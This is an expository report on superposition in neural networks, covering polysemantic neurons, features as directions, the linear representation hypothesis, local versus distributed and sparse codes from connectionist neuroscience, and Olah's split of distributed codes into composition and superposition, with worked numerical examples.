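# Superposition, distributed codes and sparsity in neural networks

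## Neurons, features and directions

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into lists of numbers, and each stage of the network works from the numbers that earlier stages produced. To treat a photograph of a dog differently from one of a car, the network has to represent the difference in those numbers. It can give each concept its own number or spread each concept over many numbers. It can also store more concepts than it has numbers by letting their patterns overlap, which researchers call superposition. The subject belongs mainly to interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a trained network computes by examining its insides.

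The obvious place to start is with single neurons, each of which holds one of the numbers the network computes, and sometimes that works. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied the neurons of InceptionV1, an image classifier, and found some that respond to curves of one orientation and others that respond to dogs' heads in any pose. But they also describe a neuron, 4e:55, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images optimised to excite this neuron contain whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, which suggests that it isn't detecting some subtle visual property shared by cats and cars.

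Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it responds to several unrelated features. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) points out that how many neurons qualify depends partly on how finely one describes the inputs, since a neuron that responds to cats and dogs has one meaning at the level of mammals and two at the level of species. A neuron that responds to whiskers and car fronts is hard to describe as having one meaning at any level. In large language models, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, judged neurons with a single clean meaning to be rare, and Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, still describe polysemantic neurons as widespread.

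Single neurons can still be useful units of study. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about a hundred neurons are enough to control a model's behaviour on a standard test of subject–verb agreement. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B for small groups of neurons that repeatedly perform the same function. One group of six neurons promotes words that begin with a vowel after the article "an". Groups of at most 128 neurons accounted for the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of held-out prompts. Most prompts remain unexplained, perhaps because their computations involve many neurons or because the search missed the right groups.

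Models also appear to represent far more concepts than a layer has neurons. A layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 of these neurons. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah reports that a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity down into a long list of candidate concepts, had found 13 million of them in the company's model Claude, far more than any plausible count of neurons in a layer. The list included some neighbourhoods of San Francisco, but Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections there. Olah guessed that each neighbourhood had a hundred or more such places, and so that the true number of concepts was at least a hundred times larger. He offered this as an informal thought, and the inference is weak, because a model might assemble an answer about a café from more general concepts instead of storing the café separately.

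### Neurons and activation vectors

Neurons are arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies each value from the previous layer by a weight, sums the results, and adds a constant called the bias. It then applies an activation function to the total. The simplest common activation function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose the incoming values are 2 and 1 and the weights are 1 and −0.5, so the weighted sum is 1.5. If the bias is −1, the neuron's value is 0.5. If the bias is −2, the total is −0.5, and the ReLU replaces it with zero. A negative bias therefore sets a threshold that the weighted sum must exceed for the neuron's value to be above zero.

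The activation vector, h, lists the values of all the neurons in one layer on one input. With m neurons, it is a point in m-dimensional space. The weighted sum in the example is the dot product of two vectors, found by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. For two vectors of length 1, the dot product is 1 when they point in the same direction, −1 when they point in opposite directions, and 0 when they are at a right angle. Vectors whose dot product is 0 are called orthogonal. Each neuron has its own direction, the vector with a 1 in that neuron's place and 0 everywhere else. Bau (2024) notes in *Geometry of Distributed Representations* that these directions are all orthogonal to one another.

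Elhage and colleagues use "neuron" only for axes that the architecture singles out, for example by applying a ReLU to each one separately. A word embedding, the vector a language model starts with for each word, has no such axes. Rotating the whole embedding space and undoing the rotation in the next set of weights would leave the model's behavior unchanged. The word "dimension" covers both neurons and the axes of an embedding.

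### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, with a value that is zero when the property is absent. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) gives "is written in French" and "contains a dog" as examples. The value depends only on the input, so one can check whether a text is in French without examining a model. It is harder to determine which properties a given network represents. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions of a feature and tentatively preferred to define features as the properties to which a large enough network would devote a neuron.

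A layer with two dimensions might represent two features, "about cats" with value f₁ and "happy" with value f₂. In the simplest code, each feature has its own neuron. Each unit of f₁ adds (1, 0) to the activation vector, and each unit of f₂ adds (0, 1). The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are the feature directions, w₁ and w₂. If f₁ = 3 and f₂ = 1 on some text, the activation vector is (3, 1).

The directions need not follow the neurons. Let w₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and w₂ = (0.8, −0.6), which are still orthogonal and of length 1. Now

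h = 3 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1 × (0.8, −0.6) = (2.6, 1.8).

Entries can be negative in this layer because it has no ReLU of its own, as in the small models that Elhage and colleagues trained. Neither neuron has the value 3 or 1, but dot products recover both values exactly. The dot product of h with w₁ is 0.6 × 2.6 + 0.8 × 1.8 = 3, and the dot product with w₂ is 0.8 × 2.6 − 0.6 × 1.8 = 1. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a rotation of this kind to show that a code can look mixed in individual neurons and still keep its features perfectly separate.

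For n features the same recipe reads

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ,

or h = Wf for short, where f is the list of feature values and W is the table of numbers whose columns are the feature directions. Only this last step has to be linear, meaning that it consists of scaling and adding. Working out from the pixels or words how much "cat" there is can be as complicated as one likes.

A readout is a rule that recovers a feature's value from h. A linear readout takes the dot product of h with a fixed vector and may add a constant. That vector need not be the feature's own direction, as Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) stress in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. Suppose "cats" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has the direction (0.6, 0.8), so their dot product is 0.6. The same text now gives h = (3.6, 0.8). Reading along each feature's own direction returns 3.6 for "cats" and 2.8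 for "happy" instead of the correct 3 and 1, because each reading includes a contribution from the other feature, called interference. Reading "cats" with (1, −0.75) gives exactly 3, and reading "happy" with (0, 1.25) gives exactly 1, because each of these vectors is orthogonal to the other feature's direction and so removes the interference.

A nonlinear readout computes more than a dot product plus a constant. The most important kind adds a bias and then applies a ReLU, as a neuron in the next layer does. If interference gives an absent feature a reading of 0.15, a bias of −0.2 followed by a ReLU changes the reading to zero. The same bias lowers the reading of a feature present with value 1 to 0.8. Other nonlinear readouts search for feature values, for example the list with the smallest total size that would produce the observed h.

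### Why only m directions can be mutually orthogonal

One can check the limit by hand in two dimensions. A third direction (a, b) orthogonal to both (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) would have to satisfy 0.6a + 0.8b = 0 and 0.8a − 0.6b = 0. The only solution is a = b = 0, and the zero vector has no direction.

If a weighted sum of nonzero, mutually orthogonal vectors equals zero, taking its dot product with any one of the vectors eliminates every other term, so that vector's weight must be zero. No vector in the set is therefore a combination of the others, and an m-dimensional space can contain at most m such vectors. If there are n features and n is greater than m, at least two of their directions must overlap.

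Having more features than dimensions guarantees only that at least one pair of directions overlaps. For example, four features in three dimensions can have three directions in one plane and the fourth at a right angle to all of them. With many dimensions, every overlap can also be small. If m directions of length 1 are orthogonal in m dimensions, the squares of another length-1 direction's dot products with them add up to 1. In the plane, the direction (1, 0) overlaps the two above by 0.6 and 0.8, and 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. In 14,336 dimensions, a new direction can spread its overlap evenly, so that its dot product with each existing direction is less than 0.01.

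When there are more features than dimensions, choosing a better readout vector is no longer guaranteed to remove all interference between features. To read one of three features in a plane exactly, regardless of the other two features' values, the readout vector must be orthogonal to both of their directions. No nonzero vector in the plane satisfies this unless those two directions lie on the same line.

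### Sparse features and sparse neuron activity

Much therefore depends on how often other features are active (nonzero) at the same time. Feature sparsity means that only a small share of the features is active on any one input. Bau's example is a feature for a dog's head, which is usually zero because most photographs don't contain a dog's head. Features of language are also sparse. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, consider a headline about Djokovic overwhelming Nadal for the Wimbledon title. A good representation should reveal that the text concerns tennis, a championship match, an event in England, a decisive victory and each of the two players. These six features are a tiny fraction of everything a headline could be about.

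Sparsity can be described by p, the probability that a given feature is active, and k, the number of features active on a particular input. (Elhage and colleagues instead report S, the probability that a feature is zero, so p = 1 − S.) If all n features have the same p, then k is np on average. For example, a thousand features with p = 0.01 give an average of ten active features per input, but if the features occur independently, about four inputs in ten will have more than ten active. Some mathematical results assume a firm upper limit on k, while others assume only a small p, and the two assumptions are not interchangeable.

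Neither number measures how many neurons are active. Suppose the directions are again (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), and only "cats" is active, with value 1. The activation vector is then (0.6, 0.8), so both neurons are nonzero even though only one of the two features is active. In a larger layer of 1,000 neurons, a feature can have a direction in which every entry is about 0.03, so that feature alone makes all 1,000 neurons nonzero. Activation vectors can therefore contain almost no zeros even when each feature is rarely active.

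Two active features can also leave a neuron silent. With the same two directions, feature values of 3 and 4 give h = (5, 0). An investigator who doesn't know the directions can therefore learn little about feature sparsity by counting zeros among the neurons. The results of Shilov and colleagues concern how few neurons a prediction depends on, which is a different question. They switched off nearly all of the 86,016 neurons in the six layers that hold their "an" group, keeping only the group itself and four neurons of a kind that ranks among the most influential on more than a fifth of all prompts. The model's predictions after "an" barely changed, although many of the neurons they switched off may well have been active.

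### The linear representation hypothesis

In a small network trained on artificial data, the experimenter can build in the relation h = Wf. For a language model, this relation is a conjecture called the linear representation hypothesis, which says that the network represents concepts as directions and that the activation vector is, at least approximately, their scaled sum. One old piece of evidence is arithmetic on word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". Elhage and colleagues add that most of what a network does is multiply and add, so a neuron in the next layer can pick up a linearly stored feature in a single step, which it could not do if the feature were stored nonlinearly.

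The linear representation hypothesis combines claims that don't always hold together. Garg and colleagues distinguish linear representation, which is the equation h = Wf, from linear accessibility, which requires that a linear readout recover every feature to within a small error. A layer can satisfy the first and fail the second. Some concepts also seem to need more than one direction. For example, language models arrange the months of the year in a circle. Olah argues in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* that the hypothesis should never have required one-dimensional features. He restates it as requiring that features combine by addition and that a stronger feature be a scaled-up version of a weaker one. A circle can meet both conditions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) goes further and treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ over which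 representations count as the same.

A more basic worry is that the hypothesis might be too easy to satisfy. Elhage and colleagues concede that whether a representation is linear depends on which features one chooses, and with odd enough features almost anything can count as linear. Peng and colleagues partly answer this worry. They assume that h = Wf holds exactly, that no input has more than k active features, that the directions are separated enough for the feature values to be recoverable, and that the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations. They then prove that no other list of features can describe the same activations with fewer active at a time, and that any shorter list needs at least 2k active on some input, which largely removes the freedom to choose features. But they also admit that a sceptic could take such a strong conclusion as a reason to doubt the premise, and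 *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the theory of language models, still lists the hypothesis as an open question.

The theory of superposition assumes that h = Wf. Its theorems about overlapping directions hold wherever that equation does, so how much of the theory applies to a particular language model depends on how closely the model's layers fit the equation.

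## Local and distributed codes

Psychologists and neuroscientists debated how groups of neurons represent things long before language models existed. They usually studied whole items, such as words, faces or animals, rather than the features in the equation h = Wf. The standard definitions of local and distributed codes come from *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986), a chapter in a founding work of connectionism, which tries to explain the mind with networks of simple neuron-like units. In a local code, each item has its own neuron. In a distributed code, each item is a pattern of activity over many neurons, and each neuron takes part in the patterns of many items.

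A code is distributed only if it meets both parts of the second definition. If ten neurons respond to the word "time" and to nothing else, the word activates many neurons, but the code is still local, and nine of the neurons are redundant.

Whether a code is local also depends on which items are being represented. Plaut and McClelland, in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, illustrate this with a well-known model of reading that has one layer of neurons for letters in particular positions and another for words. The word "time" activates four letter neurons, each of which is also active for other words. The letter layer is therefore local for letters and distributed for words.

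### How many items ten neurons can hold

Suppose every neuron is either on or off. With N neurons, a local code holds N items. If any pattern can stand for an item, there are two choices for each neuron and so 2^N patterns. In between are the codes in which exactly a neurons are on for each item. The number of these patterns is "N choose a":

N! / (a! × (N − a)!)

With N = 10 and a = 3, there are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ways to pick three neurons in order. Each set of three appears in six different orders, so there are 720 / 6 = 120 patterns.

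| Neurons on for each item | Number of patterns | Neurons that two different patterns share, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 120 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 252 | 2.5 |
| any number | 1,024 | 2.5 |

Hinton and colleagues explain that the values in the first row are low because a neuron that is rarely active carries little information. A neuron that is active a fraction q of the time carries −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) bits on average, which is 1 bit at q = 0.5 but only 0.08 bits at q = 0.01. Adding neurons quickly makes up for this. With 100 neurons and five active at a time, there are about 75 million possible patterns, compared with 100 for a local code.

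These counts are upper limits on how many items a group of on–off neurons can distinguish when it represents one item at a time. Hinton and colleagues warn that a neuron with unlimited precision could hold an infinite amount of information, so counting patterns would be pointless. For the graded neurons of a modern network, the practical limit depends on how well the next layer can distinguish similar activation vectors.

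### Grandmother cells

The traditional example of a local code in the brain is the grandmother cell, a neuron that represents one's grandmother and nothing else. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues note in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) that the idea began as a joke. Bau describes the distributed view as prevailing among neuroscientists.

Some neurons are highly selective. *Why do some neurons respond so selectively to words, objects and faces?* (University of Bristol, 2014) cites a human neuron that responded to images of Jennifer Aniston but not to other people, objects or scenes. According to Ivanitskiy and colleagues, however, the neuron also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*.

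In 2009 the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers argued that findings of this kind make local codes biologically plausible. He distinguished what a neuron responds to from what it codes for. In the reading model, the word "blur" partly activates the neuron for "blue" because the two words share letters, but that neuron still codes only for "blue". So finding that a neuron responds to more than one thing doesn't refute a local code.

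Plaut and McClelland replied in 2010 that the recordings can't establish a local code either. In one study, a single neuron out of 850 responded strongly to one face among 27, but it might have responded just as strongly to faces that weren't in the study. They cite an estimate that a familiar object activates about two in every thousand neurons in the medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus and is important for memory. The region has about a billion neurons, so each object would activate around two million of them, and each neuron would respond to 50 to 150 objects.

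They also suspect that Bowers's "codes for" is about where a network stores its knowledge. Removing the "time" neuron from the reading model removes the model's knowledge that "time" is a word, because only that neuron's connections store it. A recording of activity is poor evidence for such a claim about connections, because the same spread-out activity could come from local or distributed storage.

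Their deepest objection is about what counts as one item. Nobody has a neuron already set aside for the piece of toast they eat on a particular morning, because they have never seen it before. If there is a neuron for toast in general, rye toast and buttered toast might need their own neurons too, and wherever the list stops, some further distinction will matter in some context. One could instead give every remembered piece of toast its own neuron and let all of them help to recognise the next piece. But then the knowledge of what toast is would be spread across many neurons, so the code for toast would no longer be local.

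Bowers points out in *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells* that the grandmother cell theory was only about familiar items. This answers the objection about the single piece of toast, but it leaves open which familiar classes get a neuron. The same difficulty arises in counting polysemantic neurons.

### Sparse codes

In a sparse code, each item activates a small share of the neurons, more than one neuron but fewer than half. Sparsity is easily confused with selectivity. Sparsity concerns the share of neurons that one item activates, while selectivity concerns the share of items that activate one neuron. *Selectivity in Neural Networks* (Martin, 2021) reproduces a table by the neuroscientist Peter Földiák that illustrates both measures with ten stimuli and ten neurons. One stimulus activates a single neuron and another activates five. On average, a stimulus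 activates 24% of the neurons, and a neuron responds to 24% of the stimuli. The averages must match because both count the same 24 active entries in a table of 100.

They can still differ for the particular neurons examined. If 90 of 100 neurons never respond and each of the other ten responds to half of all stimuli, a typical stimulus activates only 5% of the neurons, yet every neuron that responds at all is unselective. In *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information*, Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015) attribute several confusions in the debate to the failure to separate these ideas.

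Plaut and McClelland also consider how closely related the things that activate a neuron are. They call a neuron "multiplex" if it responds to apparently unrelated things, which is nearly what interpretability researchers mean by "polysemantic". A sparse code can be highly multiplex. In rodents, for example, one hippocampal neuron can respond to completely different places in two very similar environments.

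The best-known model of sparse coding is from Bruno Olshausen and David Field, who in 1996 trained a program to reconstruct small patches of natural photographs by adding together different amounts of learned elements, with a penalty for using many elements at once. The learned elements were mostly short, oriented edges, much like the patterns that excite cells in the primary visual cortex. In the notation of h = Wf, the patch of pixels is h, the elements are the columns of W, and the amounts of each element are f. Olshausen and Field treated f as the activity of neurons, so in their model sparse features are sparse neurons. In a network with superposition, the activity of the neurons is h instead, so features can be sparse even when neuron activity is not. The following year, Olshausen and Field published a version with more elements than pixels, much as superposition has more features than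 neurons, but their model still had a separate neuron for every element.

### Generalisation, damage and readout

In a distributed code, similar items can share neurons, so what a network learns about one item can carry over to another. Hinton and colleagues use the example of learning that chimpanzees like onions. Suppose that five neurons are on for "chimpanzee", that four of them are also on for "gorilla", and that learning adds 0.2 to the connection from each of the five to a neuron for "likes onions". That neuron now receives 1.0 from "chimpanzee" and 0.8 from "gorilla", so the network also predicts that gorillas like onions. If it later learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, the connections from the neurons that all apes share weaken. The prediction that chimpanzees like onions then depends mainly on the neuron that distinguishes them from other apes.

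When a network with a local code learns a fact about chimpanzees, only the connections of the chimpanzee neuron change. What it has learned about gorillas is unaffected unless the designer adds a mechanism such as letting activity spread from each neuron to those for similar items. In a distributed code, items with similar patterns share neurons, which is harmful when the fact to be learned about one is unrelated to the other. Bowers and colleagues describe the extreme case, catastrophic interference, in which a network that learns new items quickly also forgets old ones quickly. They cite the neuroscientist David Marr's suggestion that the hippocampus avoids this by using sparse codes, since memories with few neurons in common interfere with one another less.

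A local code also needs a spare neuron with suitable connections for every new concept. Hinton and colleagues consider a million neurons, each with random connections to ten thousand others. The chance that at least one of them connects to six particular neurons is one in a million. With a distributed code, the network can instead create a new pattern over its existing neurons by slightly changing many connections.

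To test how such a code copes with damage, they trained a network to give the meanings of 20 three-letter words. It had 30 neurons for letters, 20 in the middle and 30 for elements of meaning, and each middle neuron took part in many words. After long training it gave the right meaning 99.9% of the time. When they then removed one middle neuron at a time, the network failed 140 of 10,000 tests. If each word had depended on its own middle neuron, each removal would have lost one word, causing about 500 failures in 10,000 tests spread evenly over the words. In 83 of the 140 failures the network gave exactly the meaning of a different word, so damage to a distributed code can produce clear but wrong answers as well as blurred ones.

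In another test they added noise to the connections of the middle neurons, which cut accuracy from 99.3% to 64.3%, and then retrained the network. It recovered much faster than it had first learned. Accuracy improved even on words that they left out of the retraining, although the pairings of words and meanings were random. Every connection helped to store every word, so retraining on some words also helped to restore the others.

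With 20 words and 20 middle neurons, this network had no need to store more words than it had neurons. Hinton and colleagues also calculated what would happen if it did. Let each word turn on u middle neurons, let each of these respond to w words, and let a neuron for an element of meaning turn on only if all u of them send it input. If a share s of all words has that element in its meaning, the chance that it turns on for a word it doesn't belong to is

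(1 − (1 − s)^(w − 1))^u.

With u = 10 and w = 20, there are twice as many words as middle neurons. The chance of a false element is about 1 in 40 million if each element belongs to 1% of words, but 23% if each belongs to 10%. The scheme therefore needs sparse meanings. The calculation assumes that the network receives one word at a time.

The main advantage of local codes is that they are easy to read out. An experimenter can look at one neuron, and the next layer needs only one connection to it. With a distributed code, the next layer has to combine several neurons, and adding up their contributions isn't always enough. Hinton and colleagues show this with a tiny language in which "wig" and "leg" are words and "weg" and "lig" are not. Suppose there is one neuron for each letter in each position, and a decision neuron should turn on when the weighted sum of their activity exceeds a threshold.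 The two words contain the same letters in the same positions as the two nonwords, so the sums for the words have the same total as the sums for the nonwords. Both words therefore can't be above the threshold while both nonwords are below it. Adding neurons for combinations of letters, such as "wi" and "le", solves this problem. These neurons needn't be local for whole words, since a larger language could use each pair in many words.

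### Several items at once

In a local code, any number of items can be present together. If the neurons for "cat" and "dog" are on, those two items are present. In a distributed code the patterns run together. Take four neurons and four items:

- cat: 1100
- dog: 0011
- car: 1010
- tree: 0101

Overlaying the patterns for "cat" and "dog" gives 1111, and so does overlaying those for "car" and "tree", so you can't tell from the result which pair produced it. Counting how many patterns are on at each neuron doesn't help, because the count is one at every neuron in both cases. This ambiguity is called the superposition catastrophe, a name that Bowers and colleagues credit to the neuroscientist Christoph von der Malsburg (1986).

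Of the three ten-neuron codes, those with more patterns are worse at showing two at once. Suppose a neuron is on in the overlay if it is on in either pattern. The local code has 45 pairs of items and 45 different overlays, so every pair can be identified from its overlay. The 120 patterns with three neurons on form 7,140 pairs but only 672 different overlays, or more than ten pairs for each. The 252 patterns with five neurons on form 31,626 pairs but only 386 different overlays, or about 82 pairs for each.

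Using fewer of the available patterns can avoid the ambiguity without returning to a local code. For example, nine neurons can be arranged in a three-by-three square, with each item turning on one row, one column or one diagonal. Diagonals that leave one side of the square continue on the opposite side. The three rows, three columns and six diagonals represent 12 items on nine neurons. Any two lines share at most one neuron, so two items can turn on at most two of a third item's three neurons. A readout that requires all three neurons therefore never reports an absent item when two items are present. With three items it can fail, because the three rows together turn on all nine neurons, and so do the three columns.

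Ivanitskiy and colleagues give a version with graded values, using two dimensions to represent amounts of red, green and blue. The three colour directions are 120 degrees apart, so equal amounts of all three cancel. A dark red with one third of full red therefore has the same vector as a salmon pink with full red and two thirds each of green and blue. If at most two of the three colours may be present, each vector represents only one colour mixture, but the code can no longer represent salmon or white.

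Hinton and colleagues found a similar condition for positions in space. A local code for the position of a dot divides the plane into small zones, with one neuron for each, so 100 neurons give a ten-by-ten grid. They proposed larger, overlapping zones. The dot turns on every neuron whose zone contains it, and the combination of active neurons identifies its position. They measured accuracy by the number of different combinations that a dot produces as it moves along a line. For n neurons with zones of radius r in a d-dimensional space, accuracy grows in proportion to n × r^(d−1). Doubling the radius therefore doubles accuracy in the plane and multiplies it by 32 in six dimensions. But several dots in one zone become hard to tell apart, so as a rule of thumb the zones should be about as wide as the spacing between dots present at the same time. Hinton and colleagues conclude that this method,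 called coarse coding, works only if the features are sparse.

Bowers thought that the superposition catastrophe might explain why some neurons in the brain are so selective. *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014), which he wrote with three colleagues, tests this in a recurrent network, whose middle layer feeds back into itself and can therefore hold earlier inputs in memory. According to the University of Bristol, a network that had to remember one word at a time learned a distributed code, in which each neuron responded to many words. When the network had to hold several words at once, it developed neurons that each responded to a single word. It also learned local codes for letters, and the more words it had to hold at once, the more local codes it learned.

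Later results make the explanation less convincing. In 2015 the same four researchers trained recurrent networks with 200 middle neurons on lists of up to nine made-up words. The 1,000 possible words each combined one of ten opening consonants, one of ten vowels and one of ten endings. Networks trained on 30 of these words could recall lists of them but did very badly on new words. Networks trained on 300 recalled new words very well, and these had learned local codes, which counts against the usual view that networks generalise because their codes are distributed. But Bowers and colleagues also report that an earlier network of this type had recalled lists of familiar letters with a distributed code, which counts against the catastrophe as a general explanation. Martin then varied the risk of the catastrophe directly and found that a higher risk didn't produce more highly selective neurons.

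One reason may be that these networks often have enough neurons to keep their patterns distinct. The rotated code for "cats" and "happy" uses both neurons for both features and still keeps the two apart. The same is possible with any set of patterns in which none is a weighted sum of the others. Because 200 neurons can hold 200 such patterns, 26 letters fit easily if their order doesn't matter, however many neurons each one turns on. The four-neuron example fails because "tree" is "cat" plus "dog" minus "car". Spreading items over many neurons therefore risks the catastrophe only when a code has more patterns than neurons, or when some of its patterns are weighted sums of others.

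### Older meanings of "superposition"

In these debates, superposition usually meant laying one pattern over another. The philosopher Tim van Gelder gave the word a more central role in 1991, when he defined distributed representation by superposed storage. On his account, a system represents several items in a distributed way if it uses the same resources for all of them. In the word network of Hinton and colleagues, for example, every connection helps to store every word. In the present sense, superposition means that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. But the middle layer of the word network has as many neurons as there are words, and only one word is active at a time. The rotated code for "cats" and "happy" also seems to satisfy van Gelder's definition, since the two features share both neurons, but it isn't superposition in the present sense because it has only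 two features in two dimensions.

In vector symbolic architectures, a family of methods for computing with symbols, "superposition" means adding vectors. Each symbol has a random high-dimensional vector, and the sum of several symbols' vectors represents the set of those symbols. The dot product of a symbol's vector with this sum shows whether the symbol is in the set. For vectors of length 1, the result is close to 1 if the symbol is in the set and close to 0 if it isn't, because random high-dimensional vectors are nearly orthogonal.

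Adding vectors in this way loses order and structure. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) gives the example of a duck and a capybara, whose vectors have the same sum whichever animal is sitting on the other. One remedy is to multiply each vector by a matrix for its role before adding, so that r = Ax + By, where x is the vector for the animal on top and y the vector for the one below. Swapping the animals then changes r. This method increases interference, because every feature now needs two directions, one for each role.

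These sums use the same arithmetic as h = Wf, and vectors that are only nearly orthogonal interfere in the same way. But the designer of a vector symbolic architecture chooses the vectors and decides when to add them, while a neural network learns its feature directions in training. In the older sense, superposition means adding vectors, so the sum of the duck and capybara vectors counts even if the two are orthogonal and the space has enough dimensions to give every animal its own orthogonal direction. In this report, superposition is a property of the whole set of feature directions, so it is present even when an input activates only one feature.

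## Composition and superposition as two kinds of distributed code

In 1989 the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe used four codes for coloured shapes to illustrate the range from local to distributed coding. In an informal note, *Distributed Representations: Composition & Superposition* (2023), Chris Olah argues that people apply the word "distributed" to two different ways of using fewer neurons, and that Thorpe's four codes don't lie on a single scale.

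### Thorpe's four codes

In this example, each stimulus is a coloured shape. The colour is red, green, blue or yellow, and the shape is a circle, ellipse, square or rectangle, which makes sixteen possible stimuli. For now, only one appears at a time. Each neuron is either on or off.

Thorpe's local code has sixteen neurons, one for each coloured shape. His semi-local code has eight, one for each colour and one for each shape, so a green square turns on "green" and "square". In the semi-distributed code, the colours share one small group of neurons and the shapes share another. Olah describes neurons A and B as jointly representing green, and D and E as jointly representing square. With three neurons in each group, one could complete the scheme like this:

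- green = A+B, red = A+C, blue = B+C, yellow = A+B+C
- square = D+E, circle = D+F, ellipse = E+F, rectangle = D+E+F

The highly distributed code has only four neurons, which give 2⁴ = 16 on-off patterns, exactly one for each stimulus. Any pattern can represent any stimulus. One stimulus must have the pattern in which every neuron is off, so the network can't distinguish it from a blank screen.

| Thorpe's name for the code | Neurons | Pattern for a green square |
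|---|---|---|
| Local | 16 | 0000 0010 0000 0000 |
| Semi-local | 8 | 0100 0010 |
| Semi-distributed | 6 | 110 110 |
| Highly distributed | 4 | 1101 (an arbitrary choice) |

### Two ways to save neurons

Each code in the table uses fewer neurons than the one above it. Olah argues that this does not make each code slightly more distributed than the last, because the semi-local and highly distributed codes save neurons in unrelated ways.

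The local code has sixteen features, such as "green square" and "red circle". The semi-local code uses composition, replacing these with eight features, the colours and the shapes, and representing each object by combining a colour with a shape. Each feature still has its own neuron, so the features' directions don't overlap.

The highly distributed code represents the sixteen features of the local code in four dimensions. Their directions have to overlap, and a readout can recover them only because one is present at a time. This is superposition, and Olah calls it maximal because the code uses every available pattern. Such codes are also called dense codes. The semi-distributed code uses both composition and superposition, because it represents the eight features of the semi-local code with only six neurons.

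| | Each feature has its own neuron | Features share neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Sixteen features, one per coloured shape | Local | Highly distributed |
| Eight features, four colours and four shapes | Semi-local | Semi-distributed |

People in machine learning often have composition in mind when they praise distributed representations. Olah's example is word embeddings, in which properties such as gender and plural have their own directions. In the semi-local code, replacing red with green changes the activation vector in the same way for every shape, because the "red" neuron turns off and the "green" neuron turns on. In the local code, turning a red circle green involves two neurons, and turning a red square green involves two others.

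As with the chimpanzees and gorillas, what a network learns about one object carries over to others that share its neurons. Suppose a network learns that green squares are dangerous by adding 0.2 to the connection from each active neuron to a "danger" neuron. With the semi-local code, a green square then sends 0.4 to the danger neuron, and a green circle sends 0.2 because it is also green. With the dense code, a green square sends 0.6, and the stimulus with the pattern 1100 sends 0.4, even though it might be a blue ellipse, which has neither the colour nor the shape. Olah therefore doubts the common claim that distributed representations offer both generalisation and more features than neurons, since generalisation comes from composition and the extra features come from superposition.

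Composition also makes a network much easier to study. If objects had ten properties with four possible values each, there would be 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 kinds of object. A researcher who found the 40 features, one for each value, could understand each separately, while in a dense code of whole objects every pattern would need its own explanation.

### The rotated local code

Rotating a local code is a third way to satisfy the definition of a distributed code, as with the "cats" and "happy" directions that each used both neurons. Olah mentions it only in a footnote and calls it trivial. A sixteen-dimensional space contains a set of sixteen orthogonal directions in which every entry is either 0.25 or −0.25. If each coloured shape gets one of these directions, every stimulus makes all sixteen neurons nonzero, so every neuron takes part in all sixteen patterns. But a dot product still recovers each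 feature exactly, and there are no more features than dimensions.

Olah sets this case aside because rotation doesn't change the lengths of the directions or the angles between them. The case also can't occur with on–off neurons. The dot product of two on–off patterns is the number of neurons they share, so they are orthogonal only if they share none. Thorpe's on–off examples therefore can't include a code that spreads every feature over every neuron while keeping their directions orthogonal. Someone who learned the subject from those examples could easily conclude that shared neurons always mean interference.

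### What a single neuron can select

The codes also differ in how much the next layer can read from them in a single step. Suppose a neuron turns on when a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. It selects a set of stimuli if it turns on for every stimulus in the set and no others. Sixteen stimuli have 2¹⁶ = 65,536 subsets, including the empty set and the full one.

| Code | Neurons | Sets that one threshold neuron can select |
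|---|---|---|
| Local | 16 | 65,536 |
| Semi-local | 8 | 6,902 |
| Semi-distributed, as completed above | 6 | 6,902 |
| Highly distributed | 4 | 1,882 |

One neuron reading the local code can select any set of stimuli. It needs a weight of 1 from each neuron whose stimulus is in the set, a weight of 0 from the others, and a threshold of 0.5.

A neuron reading the semi-local code can select "red or square" by giving the red and square neurons a weight of 1 each and using a threshold of 0.5. Raising the threshold to 1.5 selects only the red square. But no weights will select red circles and green squares while leaving out red squares and green circles. Both pairs contain red, green, circle and square once each, so their weighted sums add up to the same total. The same is true of the words "wig" and "leg" and the nonwords "weg" and "lig". Olah makes the point with black circles and white triangles.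 In general, a neuron can select a set from this code exactly when, for any two colours, the set's shapes in one of them include all its shapes in the other. This holds for 6,902 of the 65,536 possible sets.

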